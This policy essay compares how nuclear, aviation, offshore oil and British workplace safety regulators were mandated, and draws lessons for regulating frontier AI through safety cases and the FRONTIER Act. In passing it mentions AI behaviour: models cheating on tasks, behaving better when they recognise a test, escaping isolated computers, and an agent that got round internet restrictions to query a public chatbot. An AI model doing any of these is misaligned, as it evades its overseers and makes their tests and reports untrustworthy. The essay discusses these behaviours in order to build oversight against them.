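President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* describes a "preoccupation with regulations" among companies and officials, who had come to equate meeting the requirements with safety. The rules were so long and complicated that complying with them took immense effort. The commissioners thought such rules could make plants less safe by taking attention away from the hazards.

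The rules also reflected engineers' assumption that if a plant could survive the break of a huge pipe, nobody needed to worry much about lesser failures. Engineers had carefully studied this kind of break, which is so sudden that the equipment has to respond automatically. But small failures can develop slowly, and then the outcome depends on what people do.

The Kemeny Commission's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* lists several gaps that followed from this way of thinking:

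- A company applying for a licence had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently, as they did at Three Mile Island.
- Equipment labelled "safety-related" had to meet strict requirements. Other equipment was exempt from most of them, even if it could affect the plant's safety.
- When officials labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, no single plant had to solve it before getting a licence. Some of these problems then stayed unsolved for a long time.
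- The branch of the NRC that monitored operators' training was weak and understaffed. The training at Three Mile Island met the agency's standards, but according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission called those standards "shallow".

The developer in the earlier example made a mistake similar to the first of these when it tested single copies of its model without asking what several might do together.

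The NRC also collected vast amounts of data on how plants were running, but had no systematic way to look for patterns. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, though without serious damage. Inspectors often relied on companies' own records, and their manual was so long that many of them didn't understand exactly what they were supposed to do.

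The commissioners were investigating one accident, and important warnings are easier to pick out once you know what went wrong. Their findings also don't show that the NRC had too many rules. A rule requiring companies to analyse two independent failures might have prevented the accident, but somebody had to notice that the rule was missing, and the NRC's staff were mostly busy with existing rules.

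The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission improved after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It tightened the requirements for training and control rooms, and made more use of estimates of the probability of many combinations of failures. No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since. The industry deserves some of the credit, because it set up its own organisation in 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons from accidents and near misses.

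### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The FAA has to approve the design of an American airliner before the plane can carry passengers. Under its regulations, the agency must find that a new design meets the detailed standards and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. The second requirement is close to a safety mandate.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

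Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. The staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, calls the finding of compliance "mind-boggling" in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

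The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has authorised outsiders, including manufacturers' own engineers, to do some of the work. Under a programme it set up in 2005, a company such as Boeing runs a unit of employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. In many cases, these outsiders now do more than 90% of the certification work. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and keep the new and critical ones, but the House staff and other investigators found that it had delegated some work on the MAX that it should have kept.

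Under this arrangement, Boeing's representatives did the FAA's work without its duty to act on known hazards. Some noticed safety problems with the MAX and raised them inside Boeing, but didn't tell the FAA because no rule required them to. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

More FAA staff wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. The House staff describe cases where senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including over the MAX's rudder cables. A contractor reported in 2020 that 56% of employees surveyed in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and it was affecting safety.

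Another possible cause is that the FAA never examined the MAX as a new aircraft. It was the twelfth variant of a design the agency first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. Reviewers concentrated on what had changed, and the MAX didn't have to meet many of the standards the FAA had introduced since 1967. The House staff argue that this encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and to neglect its effects on the rest of the aircraft and on the pilots.

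Experts disagree about how much this mattered. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a wide range of people whether a completely new certificate would have made the aircraft safer, and reported that every expert said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The committee still thought reviewers should look harder at the combined effect of many small changes. AI developers update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide how much of an updated model to examine again.

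In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots needed, so the MAX isn't quite a case of an honest company that followed every rule. A regulator with a broad duty is as easy to mislead as one with a narrow duty if it depends on the company for its facts. Delegation itself may not be the problem, since the FAA has delegated work throughout decades when flying became much safer.

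IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would be independent of the developers they assess, which would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest seen at Boeing. The internal teams that companies promised under the White House accord are more like Boeing's representatives, except that they don't act for the government.

### Regulators that also promote an industry

The House staff quote an aviation lawyer who calls the process for amending certificates a remnant of the FAA's former duty to promote air travel. Congress removed that duty in 1996. It had dealt with a similar problem at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both encouraged civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants, so in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing to the new NRC.

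The split did not immediately change how officials behaved. Five years later, the Kemeny Commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. For example, officials were reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and kept working as they had there.

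The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased areas of the seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the royalties and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. The agency had routinely accepted companies' assurances that a blowout was unlikely, and had adopted safety standards that the industry wrote. Danielle Brian, head of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told Congress that the agency had also given a safety award to the rig's owner, Transocean, and that it largely saw itself as the industry's partner (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

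The Interior Department began to break up the agency about a month after the explosion. It moved royalty collection to a new office in October 2010 and created separate bureaus for leasing and safety a year later. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, Japan separated its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Super Intelligence Force, whose job is both to keep the US ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, combines purposes that these reforms tried to separate.

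### Why measurable goals tend to win

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If the employer rewards measurable results, the worker puts more effort into the measured tasks and may take that effort from others that matter just as much.

A simplified version of their model applies this to a regulator. An official spends effort *x* on issuing licences quickly and effort *y* on looking for unknown hazards. The official gets a reward of *a* for each unit of *x* and *b* for each unit of *y*. These rewards could be promotions or praise as well as money. The cost of the effort to the official is

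½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*

The number *k* measures how far work on one task makes the other harder. If both tasks compete for the same hours, *k* is positive. The official does best by choosing

*x* = (*a* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)

*y* = (*b* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and both rewards are 1. The official puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. Now suppose politicians complain about delays, and the reward for issuing licences rises to 2. Effort on licences triples to 2, and effort on finding hazards falls to zero, even though the reward for finding them hasn't changed and nobody has told the official to stop looking.

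Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests two remedies. An employer can avoid strong rewards for the measurable task, or give the tasks to different people. In the example, separate jobs would make *k* zero, and faster licensing would no longer take effort away from the search for hazards. This is the economic case for splitting an agency like the MMS, which could measure its royalty collection but had no way to count the blowouts it prevented.

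Officials often care more about their careers than about any particular reward. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole analysed this in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999). Observers, such as future employers, try to judge an official's talent from results that also depend on effort and luck. An official with one goal has good reason to work hard, because the result counts heavily in that judgement. Each result counts for less when an official has several goals that call for the same talent.

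In a simple case where talent and luck vary equally, one extra unit of performance on one goal raises the observers' estimate of talent by

1 / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of goals. This is a half with one goal and a quarter with three. The official therefore makes less effort in total as the number of goals grows. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also conclude that vague missions weaken effort, because officials can't tell which results observers will look at.

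These results are a reason for caution about mandates that cover many kinds of harm, as well as those that combine safety with promotion. A regulator responsible for catastrophic risk, fraud, discrimination and privacy might come to focus on whichever produced the most complaints. A regulator with only one duty, to prevent catastrophes, would have a clearer mission but still no easy way to measure success, so its officials might concentrate on something they can count, such as completed audits.

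### When combining jobs can help

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) tested the common view that regulators do worse when they have other jobs. It used the White House budget office's scores for how well federal programmes met their goals. Regulators with significant other jobs scored lower on average. The scores came from questionnaires, so they may partly reflect how well managers described their work. Agencies with several jobs may also have harder ones. Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should always split such agencies.

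His main reason is that tasks with conflicting goals may still depend on each other. In the model above, this would make *k* negative. With a *k* of −0.5 and rewards of 1, the official puts 2 units of effort into each task. Doubling the reward for licences then raises effort on finding hazards to 2.67 units, because each kind of work makes the other easier. Separating the tasks would lose this benefit.

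The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, both supervises banks and sets monetary policy. After the financial crisis of 2008, some members of Congress wanted it to give up supervision and concentrate on monetary policy. Critics said it might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Its defenders replied that supervising banks gave it data it needed to set interest rates and to decide when to lend to a bank in trouble. In 2010 Congress let the Federal Reserve keep supervising banks, but created the post of vice chairman to take charge of that work. It also moved the consumer protection work of several agencies, including the Federal Reserve, into a new bureau.

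AI oversight could involve similar connections. A government office that helps developers protect their models from theft would learn about weaknesses that a safety regulator would want to know about, and developers might be more open with officials who also helped them.

Carrigan also doubts that the MMS's dual mission caused the Gulf spill, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises his evidence. Congress gave little critical attention to the agency's safety work for most of its existence, and the agency's budget favoured revenue collection. Its safety staff had trouble sharing information with the staff who collected royalties, so regulation seems to have hindered revenue collection more than revenue collection hindered regulation.

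This is good evidence that royalty collectors weren't telling inspectors to go easy on companies. It is weaker evidence about the influence of leasing staff, who worked in the same part of the agency as the inspectors and whose goals were more likely to conflict with safety. An uneven budget is also roughly what the multiple-goals theory would predict if Congress, like an employer, rewarded the results it could measure.

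The strongest point in Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* is that splitting an agency doesn't change what politicians want from it. Carrigan notes that earlier plans to reorganise the Minerals Management Service would have brought its functions closer together. The Deepwater Horizon spill made politicians and the public question their support for drilling, but even before engineers had capped the well, attention was returning to how more exploration could hold down energy costs. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure, though it might have resisted more openly.

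*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) concentrates on the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. Because all three are famous failures, they can show that giving an agency several jobs wasn't always the cause of a disaster, but not how often agencies combine jobs successfully.

### The nuclear regulator's new mission

Fifty years after Congress separated nuclear safety regulation from promotion, it moved partway back toward combining them. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to update its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the commission adopted a statement about protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

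In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do some harm. The order also called for cuts to the agency's staff, though teams that license new reactors could grow. The following month, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners.

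Supporters of these changes have a serious argument that a regulator whose only goal is safety may be too cautious. Officials get the blame for an accident at a reactor they approved, but rarely for the air pollution from a coal plant that runs because nobody built the reactor. The order points out that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. This doesn't show that regulation was the main obstacle, since reactors also ran far over budget and had to compete with cheap natural gas.

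The new deadlines are measurable goals that could crowd out harder work. Whether they do depends partly on how many experienced reviewers the agency keeps. The deadlines might also lead staff to drop requirements that don't improve safety, as the order intends.

It could take decades to find out from the accident record whether the reforms were safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 reactors and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year. The chance of getting through ten years without a meltdown is about 90%. If the risk at every reactor doubled, the chance would still be about 82%. Ten years without a meltdown would therefore be very weak evidence that the reforms were safe.

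### Aviation's safety record

Commercial aviation has much better data. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The risk roughly halved every decade.

The FAA and its foreign counterparts had broad safety duties throughout this period, but so much else changed that it is hard to say what they contributed. Engines became more reliable, navigation and weather forecasts improved, and airlines began training crews to question a captain's mistakes. Airlines and manufacturers also had their own reasons to prevent crashes, which are expensive and frighten customers away.

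Comparing countries gives weak evidence of how much regulators affect safety. Airlines around the world fly the same models of aircraft but have very different safety records, so approval of the aircraft's design can't be the only thing that determines safety. Local regulators may account for some of the difference. But richer countries tend to have better regulators as well as better airports, maintenance and pilot training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the regulator's effect.

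Individual rules are sometimes easier to judge. In the mid-1970s the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes then became much rarer among US airlines. Some airlines had already started to install the device, so the FAA doesn't deserve all the credit, but its rule made the others install it too. Like NHTSA's later rules, this one mostly spread a technology that already existed.

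Aviation regulators have also had many failures to learn from. Crashes were once common, and a separate body investigated them and published the causes, so each crash could lead to a change in design, training or procedure. An AI regulator could learn from small incidents in the same way, but waiting for several engineered pandemics to learn from would be too harmful.

Even in aviation, a regulator with a broad duty and plenty of data can still fail to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the first major crash of a US passenger airline since 2009. Investigators found that the FAA already had records of thousands of times when helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport.

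## Can the law make the company prove that its system is safe?

Yes, and British law has done this for decades. If a prosecutor shows that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more to prevent that risk. Companies that run offshore oil platforms must also convince a regulator in advance that the platforms are safe, by submitting a safety case. Both requirements can become paperwork exercises that do little for safety. Developers of frontier AI also can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to prove that it is low.

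### The Robens report and the general duties

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. The committee reported in 1972 that there was too much law. It counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations. Many of the regulations covered particular machines or substances, and officials couldn't revise them quickly enough. The committee also thought that having so many rules encouraged people to treat safety as the inspectors' job, when those who create a risk can usually control it best.

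Robens had seen that detailed rules can leave out a serious danger. In 1966 a heap of waste from one of the Coal Board's mines slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Mining was among the most heavily regulated industries in Britain, but the tribunal that investigated found that no British law dealt with the stability of waste heaps.

Parliament adopted much of the committee's approach in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 creates a similar duty towards other people the business might endanger. Parliament kept many detailed regulations, but a company could no longer defend itself by saying that none of them covered the hazard.

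These general duties fall on companies, so they don't by themselves give the regulator a safety mandate. However, inspectors who enforce them must judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. If AI developers had a similar duty, the developer in the earlier example could not excuse a danger from models that share login credentials by saying that its framework covered only single copies.

A British parliamentary committee has suggested something like this for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm among five measures that may be necessary, alongside specific laws for known risks.

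Deaths of employees at work in Britain have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1974. The Act probably helped, but mining and heavy industry also shrank a lot, so we can't tell from the fall how well general duties work.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The standard definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Coal Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every road in its mines, but the court ruled for the miner's widow.

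Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a precaution only if he can show a "gross disproportion", meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. He must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice is only slightly greater than the risk. The court didn't say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces most of the 1974 Act, has suggested factors of up to 10 for high risks to the public.

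Section 40 of the Act puts the burden of proof on the employer. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that prosecutors need only show that the employer exposed someone to a real risk. They don't have to identify what it should have done differently. The employer must then prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

The European Commission thought the phrase let employers off too lightly and took the UK to the European Court of Justice, which rejected the complaint in 2007.

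### A comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The reasonably practicable test can require much more of a company than a test that compares benefits with risks. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefit a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss (all figures are invented). The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $500 million a year.

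The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Here the benefits are 20 times the expected loss, so the developer meets that standard without the new safeguard. An IVO could still recommend adding the safeguard, but would have no clear basis for calling the lack of one a deficiency, because the bill defines deficiencies by the same standard.

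For the reasonably practicable test, let *C* be the cost of the safeguard, *r* the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss and *d* the factor at which a disproportion becomes gross. The company must adopt the safeguard unless

*C* > *d* × *r* × *L*

In the example, *r* × *L* is $500 million. The safeguard costs less than that, so the company must adopt it even if *d* is only 1. If *d* is 3, the company would have to adopt it at any price up to $1.5 billion a year.

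The British test also has a weakness. It concerns precautions, and mostly doesn't address whether the activity should go ahead at all. If the same model brought only $500 million of benefit a year, and every available safeguard cost a hundred times what it saved, the model would fail the FRONTIER Act's test, but a company could argue under *Edwards* that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

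HSE deals with this by setting upper limits on risk. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the catastrophe in the example would kill that many people, the model would exceed the limit even with the safeguard, which only reduces the chance to 1 in 2,000. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar number of casualties to define catastrophic risk but sets no maximum probability. A law could combine the approaches by setting a maximum, requiring every reasonably practicable safeguard even when the risk is below it, and banning a model whose risks still outweigh its benefits.

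### Piper Alpha

The 1974 Act already applied to North Sea platforms when Piper Alpha exploded on 6 July 1988. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this, because the system of work permits had broken down. When a second pump failed, they started the first, and gas condensate leaked from it and exploded. Nobody could reach the fire pumps, which staff had switched to manual control to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke while they waited in the accommodation block for instructions.

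Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and found that the Department of Energy's inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety. A department inspector had visited the platform the month before and hadn't noticed the weaknesses in the permit system. The department also promoted North Sea oil production, and Cullen recommended giving its safety work to HSE. The government made the change in 1991.

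The operator, Occidental, already had a general duty to control these dangers. But nobody had required it to explain in advance how it would do so, or assigned an official to judge whether the explanation was convincing. Cullen's 1990 report therefore recommended safety cases. British nuclear sites already used them, and large chemical plants used a simpler version. The first offshore safety case regulations took effect in 1993. By the end of 1995, no platform in British waters could operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

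### What goes into a safety case

An offshore safety case usually contains:

- a description of the platform, its equipment and its operations;
- the hazards that could lead to a major accident, and how the operator looked for them;
- an assessment of how likely and how serious each accident would be, with an argument that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable;
- evidence that the company's management can keep the precautions working, including its permits, training and internal audits;
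- plans for sheltering and evacuating the crew;
- arrangements for independent specialists to check the equipment that safety depends on.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes several standard methods that engineers use to find hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team considers how each part of a process might deviate from its intended function. For example, a pipe might carry too much fluid or carry it backwards. To build a fault tree, engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

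The case then links each claim to evidence. An operator might claim that the crew can survive a gas fire until they leave the platform. It could argue that the shelter will resist fire for two hours and that an evacuation takes 45 minutes, and support this with laboratory tests of the walls and records of drills. An assessor might reply that the crew held every drill in daylight and calm weather, so the 45-minute figure doesn't apply to a storm at night.

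The regulator's review goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator submits the case months before it wants to start work.
2. Specialists in subjects such as fire, structures and human error examine it against published principles. They look for missing hazards as well as mistakes in the argument.
3. They tell the operator what is wrong, and it revises the case or changes the platform.
4. The regulator accepts or rejects the case. If it rejects the case, the platform can't operate.
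5. Once the platform is running, inspectors check that the operator does what the case describes. The operator must review the case at least every five years, and needs a new acceptance before making important changes.

Officials say they "accept" a case rather than "approve" the platform, so that the operator remains responsible if its argument is wrong. The procedure combines an adequacy assessment (steps 2 to 4) with a compliance check (step 5). California's SB 53 has a version of step 5 but none of the earlier steps.

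British waters haven't had another fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare before safety cases too. Operators also fitted better emergency shutdown valves soon after the accident, which would have made a similar fire less deadly even without safety cases. In 2007 HSE reported poor maintenance on many platforms that would all have had accepted safety cases, so acceptance didn't guarantee good maintenance.

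### Nimrod and the paper safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, prepared largely by BAE Systems only about a year earlier.

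In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have found the danger. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and saw their job as documenting its safety. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the ministry. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting the work without checking it properly.

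The Nimrod had no regulator outside the Ministry of Defence, which operated the aircraft, paid for the safety case and accepted it. An outside specialist might have asked why so many hazards were unresolved. The government created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response to the review.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method is partly to blame, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that supports this and may neglect to look for ways the system could fail. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry and proposed the name "risk cases", but he wanted to keep the method. He thought the documents should be much shorter, and that the people who operate a system should write more of them.

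### How goal-setting duties soften

An honest company can also do less than a broad duty seems to demand. Reed and colleagues describe how this happens under British data protection and financial rules, which require companies to achieve certain outcomes. In theory, it doesn't matter why a company failed. But regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed it will only have to fix the problem for the future. Companies mostly respond by setting up risk management systems. No such system prevents every failure, so a severe penalty for an isolated one is hard to justify. In practice, the duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but much weaker than a guarantee.

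Guidance has a similar effect on the 1974 Act, although the Act was never absolute. HSE tells companies that if they follow an approved code of practice, they will normally be doing enough on the matters it covers. This helps a small builder who can't work out the law from first principles, but it is less suitable for a frontier developer, whose most serious hazard may have been unknown when the guidance was written.

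A duty to achieve an outcome still rules out some excuses. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the tax authority had chosen to use the system and rely on its output.

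Reed and colleagues also point out that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence that regulators can use against it, while a company that monitors less can say it didn't know about a problem. A safety case reduces the incentive to monitor less, because the company needs the evidence to get permission to operate. But if the regulator publishes an example safety case, many companies will probably copy its headings and not look for risks beyond them.

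### Safety cases for AI

AI companies have started to use the idea themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

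The guidelines are fairly specific about what a safety case should cover. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, test whether models can escape from their isolated computers, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and decide what rate would block further training. This matters for any safety case based on tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in use.

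IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the case, including in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later release or internal use. But in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

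The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September proposals would be enough, but thinks the company would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried them out. That seems right. The vetoes are an improvement on having nobody who can say no. But OpenAI still writes the safety case, judges it and benefits from a favourable answer, much as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod aircraft.

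OpenAI's leaders have since gone further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, so for now it has no equivalent of the official who can reject a platform's safety case.

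According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers told a House of Commons select committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants high-risk systems to undergo safety assessments, with independent scrutiny, before they go into use. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, with technical advice from the AI Security Institute, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements.

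It is hard to make a safety case for a general-purpose model because the model has no single use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the argument in a safety case to deployment "in a given context". McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in a care home, where it might press too hard on a frail resident, and in a factory, where the people most at risk would probably be maintenance staff. The two settings need different safeguards. One of the researchers advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit in several different arrangements, and found it harder to analyse them all than to analyse one finished car. The problem is far more extreme for a model that millions of people use for different purposes and that some of them modify.

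### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

Offshore engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick and pumps fail, and understand how one failure leads to another. McDermid and colleagues weren't aware of anyone proposing a comparable science for the safety of general-purpose models. Developers mostly test what a model can do and add safeguards, but this doesn't give them a probability of catastrophe.

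A developer could estimate the risk of catastrophe by counting years without one. If a model has a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is 0.999 to the power of *n*. To be 95% confident that the true risk is no higher than that, the developer would need about 3,000 catastrophe-free years of operation. Running a thousand copies for three years wouldn't be equivalent, because the copies share the same flaws.

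Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is quicker but can badly understate the risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail against one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 50 uses a trick that defeats all three, about one in 48 gets through, roughly 20 times as many. McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for analysing shared failures like this from conventional safety engineering. These methods would help a developer look for such tricks, but they can't show that nobody will ever find one.

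Developers don't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe if they can show that a model isn't capable of causing one, even without safeguards. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described this type of argument in a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI. The argument works well for weak models but becomes harder to make as models improve.

An assessor often doesn't need a precise risk estimate to decide whether to require a safeguard. In the earlier example, the $300 million safeguard halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss, so it saves more than it costs if the original risk is above about 1 in 1,700 a year. If costs must be three times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, the company has to adopt it at any risk above 1 in 5,000 a year. Two assessors whose estimates differed tenfold, at 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000, would therefore both require the safeguard. Under a test that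 only compares total benefits with total risks, both would let the company do without it.

When nobody can estimate the risk even roughly, the burden of proof decides the outcome. A company that must show that a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce can't do so without a credible upper limit on that risk, so it has to adopt the safeguard. Legislators may not want to apply the same rule to whole models, because it could stop every frontier developer from operating, since none can currently prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

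A regulator could start with narrower claims that are easier to test. For example, OpenAI says that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. "This model can't reach the internet during training" is a claim about one system in a defined setting. Engineers can try to disprove it, though they might still miss something. In September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

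## What staff and expertise does each mandate need?

A compliance mandate needs fewer experts than a safety mandate, but even inspectors who enforce fixed limits do much better when they know where to look. Judging whether a company is safe takes people who understand the technology about as well as the company does, and they are scarce and expensive. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office without authorising money to staff it, and would leave most of the technical work to private assessors. Developers would choose and pay these assessors, although an experiment in India suggests that private auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit do neither.

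### Inspectors who choose their targets

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution, and its regulator can close a plant or cut off its electricity. But there are far more polluting plants than inspectors can visit regularly, so officials have long used their own judgement about which ones to inspect. This discretion could help them find the worst polluters, but it also lets them favour particular companies.

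Four economists worked with the regulator to test the effect of more frequent inspections when officials couldn't choose where the extra ones went. J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, summarizes the design in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to treatment and left the other 479 under the usual system. Each treated plant was to get an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. An environmental engineer and a scientist carried out each visit.

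The programme roughly doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that plants only slightly increased their compliance. By some measures the regulator looked much more effective. In a working paper on the same experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the standards. But the average inspection cost plants in the treatment group only about half as much as in the comparison group, because the random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters, who faced the serious penalties.

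The researchers then built a model of how officials chose which plants to inspect. They estimated that half of the plants got less than one inspection a year under the usual system, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In the model's simulations, inspections of plants that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

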